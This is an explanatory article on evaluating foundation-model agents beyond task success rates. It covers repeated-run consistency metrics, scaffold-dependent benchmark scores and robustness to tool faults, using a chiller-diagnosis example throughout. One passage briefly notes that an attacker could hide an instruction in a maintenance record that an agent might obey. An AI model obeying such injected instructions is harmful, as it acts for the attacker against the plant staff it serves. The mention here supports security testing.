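# Evaluating foundation-model agents beyond task accuracy: robustness, failure modes and operational constraints

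## What an agent evaluation measures and what a success rate leaves out

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on broad data and usable for many different tasks. Most foundation models inside agents are large language models (LLMs), which read and write text, though some also take in images or sensor signals. An agent is a system in which a foundation model chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. For example, it might search a database, read the results and decide what to do next. The most often quoted measure of an agent's performance is its task success rate, the share of test tasks it completes correctly.

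The model only produces output, such as text requesting an action. A tool is a function that carries out the request, for example by querying a database. The scaffold, often called a harness, is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory and runs the action loop. In each turn, the scaffold sends the model the goal and the record so far, the model returns a tool call, and the scaffold executes the call and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or money. The trajectory, or trace, is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and observations from that run. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that different agents can take the same test.

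The boundary between a chatbot and an agent is less settled. In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) count a system as an industrial agent only if it acts autonomously towards specified objectives and relies centrally on a foundation model to interpret the situation, decide and act. A program that only writes text does not qualify, though they concede that some conversational search tools are borderline cases.

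### A chiller that is losing efficiency

*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang et al., 2026) describes maintenance agents that combine operating data, alarms, maintenance records and past fault cases to diagnose machine faults and help choose remedies. At a plant with several chillers, which cool water for air conditioning or industrial processes, an engineer might ask such an agent why chiller 2 is losing efficiency, meaning that it delivers less cooling per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

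The agent calls one tool to fetch six weeks of temperatures, pressures and power readings. Over that period, the refrigerant in the condenser, the part that gets rid of the heat, has become several degrees hotter relative to the cooling water. The agent uses a second tool to open the maintenance history, where the last recorded cleaning of the condenser tubes was eighteen months ago. It concludes that deposits in the tubes are blocking heat transfer. It then uses a third tool to draft a work order for a cleaning, which a supervisor has to approve.

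Suppose an evaluator collects 100 past cases of this kind, in which engineers established the true cause, and the agent names the right cause in 80 of them. If each success scores 1 and each failure scores 0, the success rate is the total score divided by the number of tasks, here 80/100 or 80%. That rate depends on what counts as a success. If naming the right cause is enough, an agent that never opened the maintenance history and guessed dirty tubes because they are common scores 1 on the case above. If the work order must also name the right machine and the right job, some of the 80 successes will probably become failures.

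Even with a strict rule, a plant manager who knows only the 80% is missing most of what would decide whether to use the agent:

- Would the agent reach the same diagnosis if the engineer asked again with the same data? An agent that always solves the same 80 cases averages 80%, and so does one that solves any given case four times in five.
- What does it do when the sensor database times out, when a supplier renames the fields a tool returns, or when the engineer words the question differently?
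- Does its stated confidence drop when it is likely to be wrong, so that the supervisor knows to look harder?
- How much harm do the 20 failures do? An unneeded cleaning wastes a day of labour. Shutting down the wrong chiller in a heatwave is another matter.
- How do the failures come about, and at which step? A misread unit in the first query needs a different repair from a bad inference at the end.
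- How long does a diagnosis take, what does it cost, and could the plant's own computers run it?
- Does the plant have the sensor readings and records that the test took for granted?
- Do the 100 cases resemble the faults of next year, and did whoever graded the answers grade them correctly?

Two agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks can differ in how consistent they are between runs, how robust they are to disturbances, how well they warn of likely failure, and how much harm their failures do. Together these properties make up an agent's reliability, and a success rate averaged over single attempts doesn't show any of them.

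### One model, two scores

A success rate also describes a model and its scaffold together, although headlines tend to attribute it to the model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is the clearest recent example. It puts an agent into small turn-based game environments without stating the rules or the goal. The agent has to explore, work out what counts as winning and then win, which humans can do in all of the environments.

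Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a November 2026 model, scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, which ARC Prize uses to compare providers. Other companies' models show the same kind of gap.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
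| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapted score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a leaderboard that does not label the setup. The score is presumably an adapted one, because the leaderboard's entry for Gemini 4 Argon matches the adapted figure that Faisal gives. On the standard setup, Anthropic's model leads OpenAI's by almost 11 points. With adapters, OpenAI's model leads Anthropic's, and all three models are within three points of each other. A buyer using this benchmark to choose between them would therefore pick a different model depending on which setup produced the scores.

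The setups differ in what the model retains from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 analysis of an earlier model in the same line, reports that the standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction), so that the model can reuse earlier work.

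ARC Prize ran that earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model works through a problem before it acts. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard scaffold and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. A setting that makes a large difference under one scaffold can therefore hardly matter under another, and a team that tunes its agent on the first may be tuning the wrong thing. ARC Prize also tried a third scaffold that let the model write and run its own code, which it used to build map readers, route planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare them directly with its tests on people, who had no such aids.

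The dispute over which score is the real one predates both models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect in July for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had officially scored 7.8% because, as The Decoder explained, the official scaffold discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark never measures a model alone. ARC Prize replied that a uniform setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both have a point, because ARC Prize wants to rank models under equal conditions, while OpenAI wants to know what its model can do with the features designed for it. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score with labels. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role, because the adapter only preserves and condenses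 what the model has already worked out.

A plant manager needs yet another score, for the model running inside the plant's own scaffold, with its sensor queries, memory and time limits. If the plant changes the scaffold after the test, it has to test the model again.

Besides completion, ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, and GPT-6 Astra with the adapter needed fewer of them than the median human on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize points out that the environments are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most places where people would want an agent to work. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on GPT-6.2 Astra from ten days after its perfect score, found user feedback mostly negative and judged the model poor at working out what a user wanted. This is one commentator's reading of scattered reactions, not a measurement, but a game would be unlikely to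 expose such a weakness because its designers fixed the goal in advance.

### How far industrial agents have got

Industrial agents are at an earlier stage than one might expect from scores near 100%. In September 2025, Henkel and colleagues searched four bibliographic databases for work published since 2020 and screened 2,341 distinct publications. An LLM scored titles and abstracts for relevance, using a threshold the reviewers had calibrated on hand-labelled samples, and the reviewers then assessed the remaining texts in full. They kept 88 publications, each describing an actual implementation or case study in which a foundation model took part in control or decisions. Of these, 80 date from 2024 or 2025.

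Technology readiness levels (TRLs) rate maturity on a nine-step scale, from basic principles at 1 to proven operation at 9. Of the 88 publications rated, 66 (75.0%) fell at TRL 4 to 6, which covers laboratory validation and demonstration, and 14 (15.9%) fell at TRL 1 to 3. Only 8 (9.1%) offered deployment-oriented evidence at TRL 7 to 9. That band starts with system prototypes, so the number of agents in routine use may be smaller still.

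The 9.1% figure is a rough estimate. Companies with a working system often have little incentive to publish it, or have signed agreements not to, which would lower the figure. The reviewers also frequently had to infer a TRL from how a paper described its tests. Their search closed more than a year ago, and models have improved a great deal since. However, in October 2026 Ren and colleagues still described industrial applications as being at an early stage and often reliant on predefined workflows. They didn't provide a count, but nothing in their overview suggests that the situation has reversed.

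The chiller agent would be a fairly typical member of this collection. User assistance was the most common purpose, in 71 of the 88 publications, and 24 dealt with diagnosis and fault management. Its likely troubles are typical too. Henkel and colleagues collected 308 mentions of limitations and sorted them into themes, of which these were the most frequent:

| Theme | Mentions (of 308) | Share | What the publications reported |
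|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation and real-world validity | 44 | 14.3% | Tests only in simulation, on narrow benchmarks or at a single site |
| Hallucination and instability | 33 | 10.7% | False statements, numerical errors, different behaviour on repeated runs |
| Data quality and scarcity | 33 | 10.7% | Too little domain data, reliance on synthetic or biased data |
| Compute cost and latency | 29 | 9.4% | Slow responses, high cost, trouble serving many requests at once |
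| Prompt sensitivity | 22 | 7.1% | Results that shift with wording, ordering or format |
| Integration and tooling | 20 | 6.5% | Difficult connections to existing industrial software |
| Tool use and executability | 17 | 5.5% | Misused tools, invalid code, plans that cannot run |
| Privacy and security | 16 | 5.2% | Data leaks, dependence on outside providers, malicious instructions hidden in inputs |

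The shares are of mentions, not of publications, and one publication can appear under several themes. Henkel and colleagues also warn that how often authors mention a limitation does not show how severe it is, since papers differ in what they report and in how much detail. Privacy comes last in the table with 16 mentions, but it could rule out an agent at a plant that may not send its operating data to an outside company, whatever the agent's success rate. Generalisation may top the list partly because it is the easiest limitation to admit, since anyone who tested at only one site can report it without running another experiment.

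Henkel and colleagues found evidence of robustness and resilience, meaning the ability to react to disturbances, in 30 of the 88 publications they reviewed, which suggests that many researchers have not been testing for it. Most of the systems did not demonstrate that they could keep working, or at least degrade gracefully, when one component failed, such as the maintenance database in the chiller example. Real-time capability was reported in 27 publications. The reviewers accepted these claims as reported, although several of the publications gave no response time. In some cases the fast part was a sensor-monitoring module and not the agent.

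Shared benchmarks for industrial agents are still scarce. Evaluation and benchmarking was the second most common topic in the reviewers' count of requests for future work, with 12 of 98 mentions, behind model tuning and open-source models with 13. Henkel and colleagues ask evaluators to explicitly cover robustness, failure modes and operational constraints (latency, compute costs and data availability) alongside task performance. They also want studies that follow a system over time under realistic operating conditions, which a single run through 100 old chiller cases would not provide.

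## Whether an agent gives the same result twice

Running an agent once on each of the 100 chiller cases shows how many it solved on that occasion. A second round could produce the same total with a different set of successes, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, and a different word early on can lead to a different tool call. The evaluator therefore has to run the same cases several times under the same conditions to measure the agent's consistency, which is how similar the runs are in their outcomes, the actions the agent takes, and the time and money it uses.

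### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs of a task succeeds. It suits code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from k attempts. An airline customer asking for a refund gets only one attempt. For such tasks, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k runs succeed, averaged over tasks. In the benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, using a database and a set of company rules.

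When k is 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so an evaluator runs each task n times, counts the successes c and computes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction in the pass^k formula is the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. If a task succeeds in four of five runs and k is 2, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.60. Squaring the observed success rate of 4/5 would give 0.64, but this method overestimates on average. n must be at least k, and if they are equal, a task adds to pass^k only when every run succeeds.

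Suppose two agents each face ten chiller cases. Agent A always solves the same eight and fails the other two. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each case on each attempt.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | above 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The 0.33 is 0.8 to the fifth power, the chance that agent B solves a given case in all five runs, so it will do that for only about a third of the cases. The bottom row uses a formula from the Princeton study described below. Agent A is easier to work with because once the engineers know which two kinds of fault it fails on, they can send those to a person, whereas agent B could fail on any case.

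But agent B has an advantage if the plant can run it five times and take the diagnosis that most runs agree on. At least three of the five runs will be right on 94% of cases, while agent A stays at 80% however often it runs. Voting works for a diagnosis because the agent can repeat it without touching the machine, but it doesn't work for an action such as shutting down a chiller.

In early tests, agents often failed to repeat their successes. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites τ-bench results in which agents succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run but on only 25% across repeated trials.

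A low pass^k can mean that an agent is weak, erratic or both. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this family of customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, separates the two by dividing pass^3 by the success rate. The ratio is the chance that, if one run of a task succeeds, the other two also succeed. It is 1 for agent A and 0.64 for agent B.

Averages also hide changes in individual tasks. If a new prompt makes ten tasks dependable and ten others erratic, pass^k may not change. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds McNemar's test, which compares how many tasks became consistently solved after a change with how many no longer were.

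### Measuring outcomes, actions and resources

None of these figures describes how the agent reached its result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) breaks consistency down further, as part of a framework of twelve metrics. The Princeton University group looked at what engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields require of a system, and arrived at the same four properties that distinguished two chiller agents with equal success rates. It calls them consistency, robustness, predictability (how well the agent warns of likely failure) and safety, in the narrow sense of limited harm.

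For consistency, the evaluator runs each task K times. If p is the share of those runs that succeed, then:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The score is 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, where p is the share of runs that succeed, p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcomes, and 0.25 is the largest value that variance can take. With five runs, the only possible scores are 1 for a unanimous result, 0.36 for a four-to-one split and 0.04 for a three-to-two split.

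The 0.36 for agent B is the score it would get over very many runs. With only five runs, it would average about 0.49, because on some tasks all five results would agree by luck. A small number of runs therefore makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is.

The preprint used a faulty formula, which matters when comparing published figures. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the old calculation estimated the variance of a larger population from the sample. For pass-or-fail data, the measured spread then exceeded its allowed maximum whenever the runs disagreed, so the score went negative and the program raised it to zero. A task solved four times in five thus counted as no more consistent than one solved three times in five. Several readers noticed the mistake, and the June 2026 version, which supplies the results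 given here, corrects it.

Two further measures compare trajectories, both by taking every pair of runs on the same task and averaging:

consistency of action mix = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence

consistency of action order = 1 − average (edit distance ÷ length of the longer sequence)

The evaluator compares the mix of actions in two runs by calculating what share of each run's actions were searches, database queries, messages and so on. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a standard measure of the difference between the two sets of shares. It is 0 when they are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when the runs have no type of action in common. The edit (Levenshtein) distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one run's sequence of actions into the other's.

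The chiller agent might fetch sensor readings, open the maintenance history and draft a work order on Monday, then swap the first two steps on Tuesday. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the score for the mix is 1. Turning Monday's sequence into Tuesday's takes two edits in a sequence of three actions, so the order score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

Both measures compare whole runs, including the steps after the runs diverge. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) proposes comparing an agent's behavior only at points where two runs have the same history so far. This would help find where the runs diverge.

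The last measure covers resources such as cost, time and calls to outside services:

resource consistency = exp(−average coefficient of variation)

The score falls as the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of cost divided by its mean, rises. It is 1 if cost never changes, 0.61 if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 0.37 if the two are equal. Rabanser and colleagues count only successful runs, so that runs that give up early aren't treated as cheap ones. They give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which would make budgeting unreliable.

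The consistency score is the average of the outcome, trajectory and resource scores, after the two trajectory measures are averaged into one. Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of that average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise look fine. They advise readers to look at the separate metrics that matter for their own use, not just the overall score.

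### Fifteen models, five runs per task

The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. GAIA's grader accepts only answers that match the reference. The group also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 that contain errors. τ-bench's grader checks whether the agent left the database in the correct state. Each model attempted every task five times, for a total of 825 runs per model on GAIA and 130 on τ-bench, not counting tests under altered conditions. All models used the same scaffold on a given benchmark.

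The group set the temperature to zero where it could. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so one would expect identical runs.

Runs still differ, partly because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process requests from many customers in batches. The batch size and the scheduling of work on the chip can both alter the order of the additions, and with it the last digits of a token's score. This rarely matters unless two tokens have nearly equal scores. Then the model may write a different word, which may change a tool call and leave the agent working from different observations.

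Some of the remaining variation has causes other than rounding, and some comes from outside the agent. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at their providers' default settings. Web pages can change between two GAIA runs, and the customer in τ-bench is a language model whose messages vary. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) has a cleaner design. It pairs 19 tasks with ten simulated tools that always return the same response to the same call, so any difference between runs must start with the model. However, this setup is less realistic, and 19 tasks is a small sample.

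### What the repeated runs found

Over 24 months of releases, success rates rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed tools and rules make consistent behaviour easier than the open web does, but say that task difficulty or the test procedure may also contribute. Among the other dimensions, calibration and safety improved noticeably, while most models already handled the technical faults in the test well.

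The overall gain is small partly because of the scale. The least accurate model on the dashboard succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but still has a reliability score of 0.69, because failing a task every time counts as consistency and the robustness metrics compare a model only with its own normal performance. The top model scores 0.87, a gain of 0.18 out of a possible 0.31, or more than half.

In late November 2026 the dashboard listed the same 15 models. Its latest additions include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April, which are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. It has no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so it is unknown whether the trend has continued since May.

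The dashboard's page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, with its counterparts for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2, and the leaderboard's *Benchmark: GAIA* break consistency into its parts:

| Model and benchmark | Success rate | Outcome | Action mix | Action order | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025), τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
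| GPT-5.5 (April 2026), τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

GPT-5.5 has an outcome consistency of 0.60 on GAIA. If two of its five runs on a task are picked at random, both succeed about 50% of the time, both fail about 25% of the time, and one succeeds while the other fails in the remaining 25%. A user who asks the same question twice therefore has about a one in four chance of getting a different outcome the second time.

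On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's success rate was nearly four times Claude 3 Haiku's, but its outcome consistency was only 0.07 higher. Small differences in consistency mean little because the test has only 26 tasks, and a single task that goes from four successes in five runs to five adds 0.025. The consistency gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is hardly larger than that.

Rabanser and colleagues find that agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, a pattern they call "what but not when" and see as a sign of weak planning. However, by definition the order score can never be higher than the score for the mix of actions, because any difference in the mix also requires edits to the sequence. The order score also falls when one run is longer than the other. If an agent makes each call once in one run and twice in the next, the mix is the same but the order score is 0.5,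 even though the plan hasn't changed. The size of the gap between the two scores is still informative. For GPT-5.5 it is 0.18 on GAIA and 0.07 on τ-bench, so it is larger where the agent has more freedom.

Cost and effort are also less steady on GAIA, and for most models they become less predictable as the tasks get harder. Gemini models and many Claude models take far more actions on difficult questions. In most models, the consistency of outcomes rose or fell steadily from the easy level to the hard one. The researchers had thought outcomes might vary most on tasks of medium difficulty, because models would solve easy tasks every time and hard ones never.

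Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The leaderboard's *Key Findings* attributes this to larger models having more ways of solving a problem, so their runs vary more. Another part of the explanation is probably that a model that repeatedly fails the same questions also scores as consistent. On GAIA, a model that answers 12.9% of the questions correctly has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as models that answer 68.5%, 73.3% and 79.2% correctly.

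Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because they ran with their providers' default randomness while the other models ran at temperature zero.

### Three rounds of business tasks

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark from the software company Salesforce, tests newer models on 555 tasks in nine business areas. Customer relationship management (CRM) software stores a company's records of its customers and its dealings with them. Each task starts from a freshly reset set of records and proceeds as a conversation with a simulated user. A task succeeds only if every check passes. Depending on the task, the checks cover the right tool calls in the right order, the right final records, the reply to the customer, and the absence of forbidden actions.

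Banerjee and colleagues ran 16 systems through the whole set three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first in every round, with an average success rate of 85.53% and a standard deviation between rounds of 1.66 percentage points. It solved 434 tasks all three times, so its pass^3 is 78.20%. Pass^3 would have been about 63% if every task had had the same 85.53% chance of success, and 85.53% if the model had always solved the same tasks. The actual figure is roughly two thirds of the way from the first value to the second. By the ratio from *SEATauBench*, a task that Gemini solved in one round had a 91% chance of being solved in both other rounds.

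Gemini solved 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but these totals don't show that 30 tasks changed outcome, 15 from success to failure and 15 from failure to success.

Repetition also matters for choosing between systems. The main leaderboard uses only the first round, in which the top eight systems fall within 2.88 percentage points of each other. Gemini's score changed by the same amount between its first and second rounds, from 464 solved tasks to 480. Correlations between the rankings of any two rounds ranged from 0.869 to 0.934, where 1 would mean an identical order, so strong systems stayed near the top while closely ranked systems swapped places. A company could safely use a single round to rule out the weakest candidates, but not to choose between the third and the fifth.

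### Two objections

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on capability gains alone to make agents consistent. A model that never fails is perfectly consistent, but agents on realistic tasks are far from perfect accuracy, and harder benchmarks keep it out of reach. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same success rate can differ in consistency as much as agents A and B do.

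Agents with the same success rate can differ widely in outcome consistency. By the definition of this measure, the lowest possible long-run score for an agent with an average success rate a is (2a − 1)². At 80%, the score can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so the success rate is a poor guide to consistency. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. A high enough success rate therefore makes it redundant to measure consistency separately, but the best average in *CRM-Agent-Bench* is still below 86%.

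The objection has more force against the claim that consistency has stagnated. As models improve, they usually go from never solving a task to solving it sometimes, then always, so average consistency can dip even as the agent becomes more useful. Among the GAIA models that scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, two random runs both succeed on about 8% of tasks for the weakest model and about 74% for the strongest. That difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use an agent, but outcome consistency doesn't capture it, so it makes sense to report pass^k as well.

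Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues agree that the right level of consistency depends on the application. Where variety has value, they say, evaluators may leave trajectory consistency out of the total or use it only for diagnosis. They think it matters most where someone has to audit or reproduce the process.

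This is a sensible reply, but if each evaluator drops a different component, the totals are no longer comparable. For the chiller agent, the distinction is fairly easy to draw. The order in which it opens the maintenance history and the sensor readings doesn't matter to anyone at the plant, but it would matter if the agent skipped the history on some days or named different faults on different days from the same data.

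An agent that takes different paths on repeated runs may also be more likely to fail. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* reports that TSS, one of its measures of similarity between runs, was clearly related to whether the agent got the task right (an effect size of 0.81, which is conventionally large), while another, AC, was not. It also cites earlier work in which agents answering questions took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, and the less consistent agents failed more often. Hard tasks might cause both the variation and the failures, in which case forcing an agent onto a fixed path would not make it more accurate. A plant could still run a diagnosis three times and send it to an engineer if the runs take different paths.

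## How agents cope with faults, changed tools and reworded instructions

Repeating a test under identical conditions shows how much an agent's results vary on their own. Robustness is how well the agent maintains its performance when tools fail, interfaces change or users reword their instructions. To measure it, an evaluator runs the same tasks with and without a deliberate disturbance and compares the success rates. In fault injection, the disturbance is an error that the evaluator causes, such as a timeout.

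These tests cover only accidental problems. An attacker looks for an input that will mislead the agent, such as an instruction hidden in a maintenance record. An agent that copes with random timeouts may still obey that instruction. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their reliability metrics, so a plant has to test for them separately.

### Comparing disturbed with normal performance

The Princeton group scores robustness as a ratio with a ceiling of 1:

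robustness = min(disturbed success rate ÷ normal success rate, 1)

It computes this separately for tool faults, changes to the environment and reworded instructions, then averages the three.

Dividing by the normal success rate avoids penalizing a weak agent for tasks it could never do, but it also hides how many tasks the agent solves. An agent whose success rate falls from 0.90 to 0.72 when disturbed scores 0.80, while an agent that stays at 0.50 scores 1.00 even though it solves 22 fewer of every 100 disturbed tasks. Anyone choosing between them needs the normal and disturbed success rates as well as the ratio.

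Chance affects the ratio too. Even if the disturbance had no effect, Agent B, which solves any given chiller case four times in five, might happen to solve 84 of 100 cases in the normal round and 76 in the disturbed one, and so score 0.90. Luck in the other direction doesn't offset this, because the ratio is capped at 1. The evaluator therefore has to repeat both rounds.

### Tools that report an error

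In a fault test, software between the agent and its tools replaces some of the tools' responses with faults. In the Princeton study, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, internal server errors 25%, rate-limit errors 20% and network failures 15%. The other 10% were incomplete, malformed or empty responses.

An agent's response to a fault should depend on how long the fault lasts. If the sensor database times out, the chiller agent should wait briefly and try again. If the maintenance system refuses access, retrying won't help, so the agent should find another source or tell the engineer that its diagnosis ignores the cleaning history. A timeout from the work-order tool needs more care because the order may have gone through, and retrying without checking could create a second one.

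Most of the 15 models in the Princeton study coped well, with fault scores close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA. But the test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the injector itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, before the agent sees the fault. A fault therefore reaches the agent on only 2.1% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that makes 20 calls has about a one in three chance of encountering a fault.

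Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested one model at much higher failure rates in *AgentCE-Bench*. The agent fills the gaps in a timetable or similar plan, using tools to look up candidates and check constraints. In the course-scheduling tasks, they rejected 0%, 10% or 30% of tool calls at random. The scores of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B fell noticeably at 10% and further at 30%, especially on tasks with many gaps and many misleading candidates.

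This model averages 156 steps per task across the benchmark, so a 10% rejection rate means about 16 rejections per task. Repeating a rejected call would work nine times in ten, so the model presumably often did something else. The test covers only one model and one kind of task, so it is weak evidence about agents in general.

Longer tasks suffer more partly because, when the fault rate applies to each tool step, a task with more steps is more likely to meet a fault. The rate also applies to each step in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), whose benchmark uses the same set of random seeds for every system it compares so that none wins by drawing easier faults.

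Retrying doesn't help if the fault is permanent. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) searched for reported faults in 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public software projects that offer tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In the resulting mix, 91% of faults were permanent and 71% were explicit errors. They injected this mix into 25 tasks, using two open models of different sizes in three agent frameworks. The average completion score, graded by another language model on a ten-point scale, fell from 8.08 to 3.23.

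That is a ratio of 0.40, compared with nearly 1 in parts of the Princeton study. The ratio for a typical plant probably lies between the two. People rarely report faults that go away by themselves, so the mix contains too many permanent faults, which is why Iannillo and colleagues treat it as a stress test. Some of the loss is also unavoidable because each task relied on a single tool server, so an agent that correctly reported that the server was down still couldn't finish the task.

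When faults occurred, the larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one, although the data can't rule out a modest difference in either direction. The choice of framework seemed to matter more. But one framework encountered an average of 8.6 faults per run, while the other two encountered about two, so it is hard to tell whether a framework did better because it handled errors well or because it encountered fewer of them.

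### Tools that return wrong data without an error

A timeout is a clear sign that something went wrong, but incomplete data can look normal. If the sensor database returns two weeks of readings instead of the six the agent requested, the agent has to detect the gap itself. It should compare the data with what the task implies, repeat the request, and report the gap if it remains.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, compared the two situations directly. Their benchmark has 382 tasks drawn from 100 workplace scenarios, such as emergency triage and production scheduling. Since few hospitals or factories would open their systems to a test, a language model simulates the workplace and writes the tool responses. All 15 models took the test without faults, and nine of them also took it under three fault conditions:

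- visible errors, such as timeouts and server failures;
- silent faults, such as missing fields, shortened lists and outdated values;
- a roughly even mixture of the two.

By default, each run contained two faults, each lasting two consecutive tool calls. The tools returned normal data again if the agent kept calling them. The tasks average 16 tool calls. The table gives completion rates in percent. The worst-case score in the last column is the lowest of the three rates under faults, divided by the rate without faults.

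| Model | No faults | Silent faults | Visible errors | Mixed | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 63.1 | 73.3 | 65.2 | 0.87 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9 | 47.1 | 52.9 | 46.9 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 75.9 | 67.0 | 0.84 |
| GLM-5 | 62.6 | 52.6 | 59.4 | 47.4 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 53.9 | 68.1 | 63.9 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6 | 56.0 | 59.9 | 51.6 | 0.74 |
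| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9 | 51.6 | 61.0 | 54.2 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4 | 45.0 | 62.8 | 52.9 | 0.70 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1 | 40.6 | 50.0 | 40.1 | 0.63 |
| Average | 67.5 | 53.4 | 62.6 | 54.4 | 0.77 |

Every model completed fewer tasks with silent faults than with visible errors. Hu and colleagues also rank silent faults as harder than the mixture, but the averages differ by one percentage point, and five of the nine models did worse under the mixture.

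The ranking shows the weakness of ratios because it places MiniMax M2.7 above GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 completes at least 20 percentage points more of the tasks in every condition.

The worst-case score also ranks models differently from the average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handles visible errors well but silent faults poorly, while DeepSeek V3.2 loses a fair amount of performance in every condition. Sonnet has the higher average across the three ratios (0.83 to 0.80), but DeepSeek has the higher worst-case score (0.74 to 0.70).

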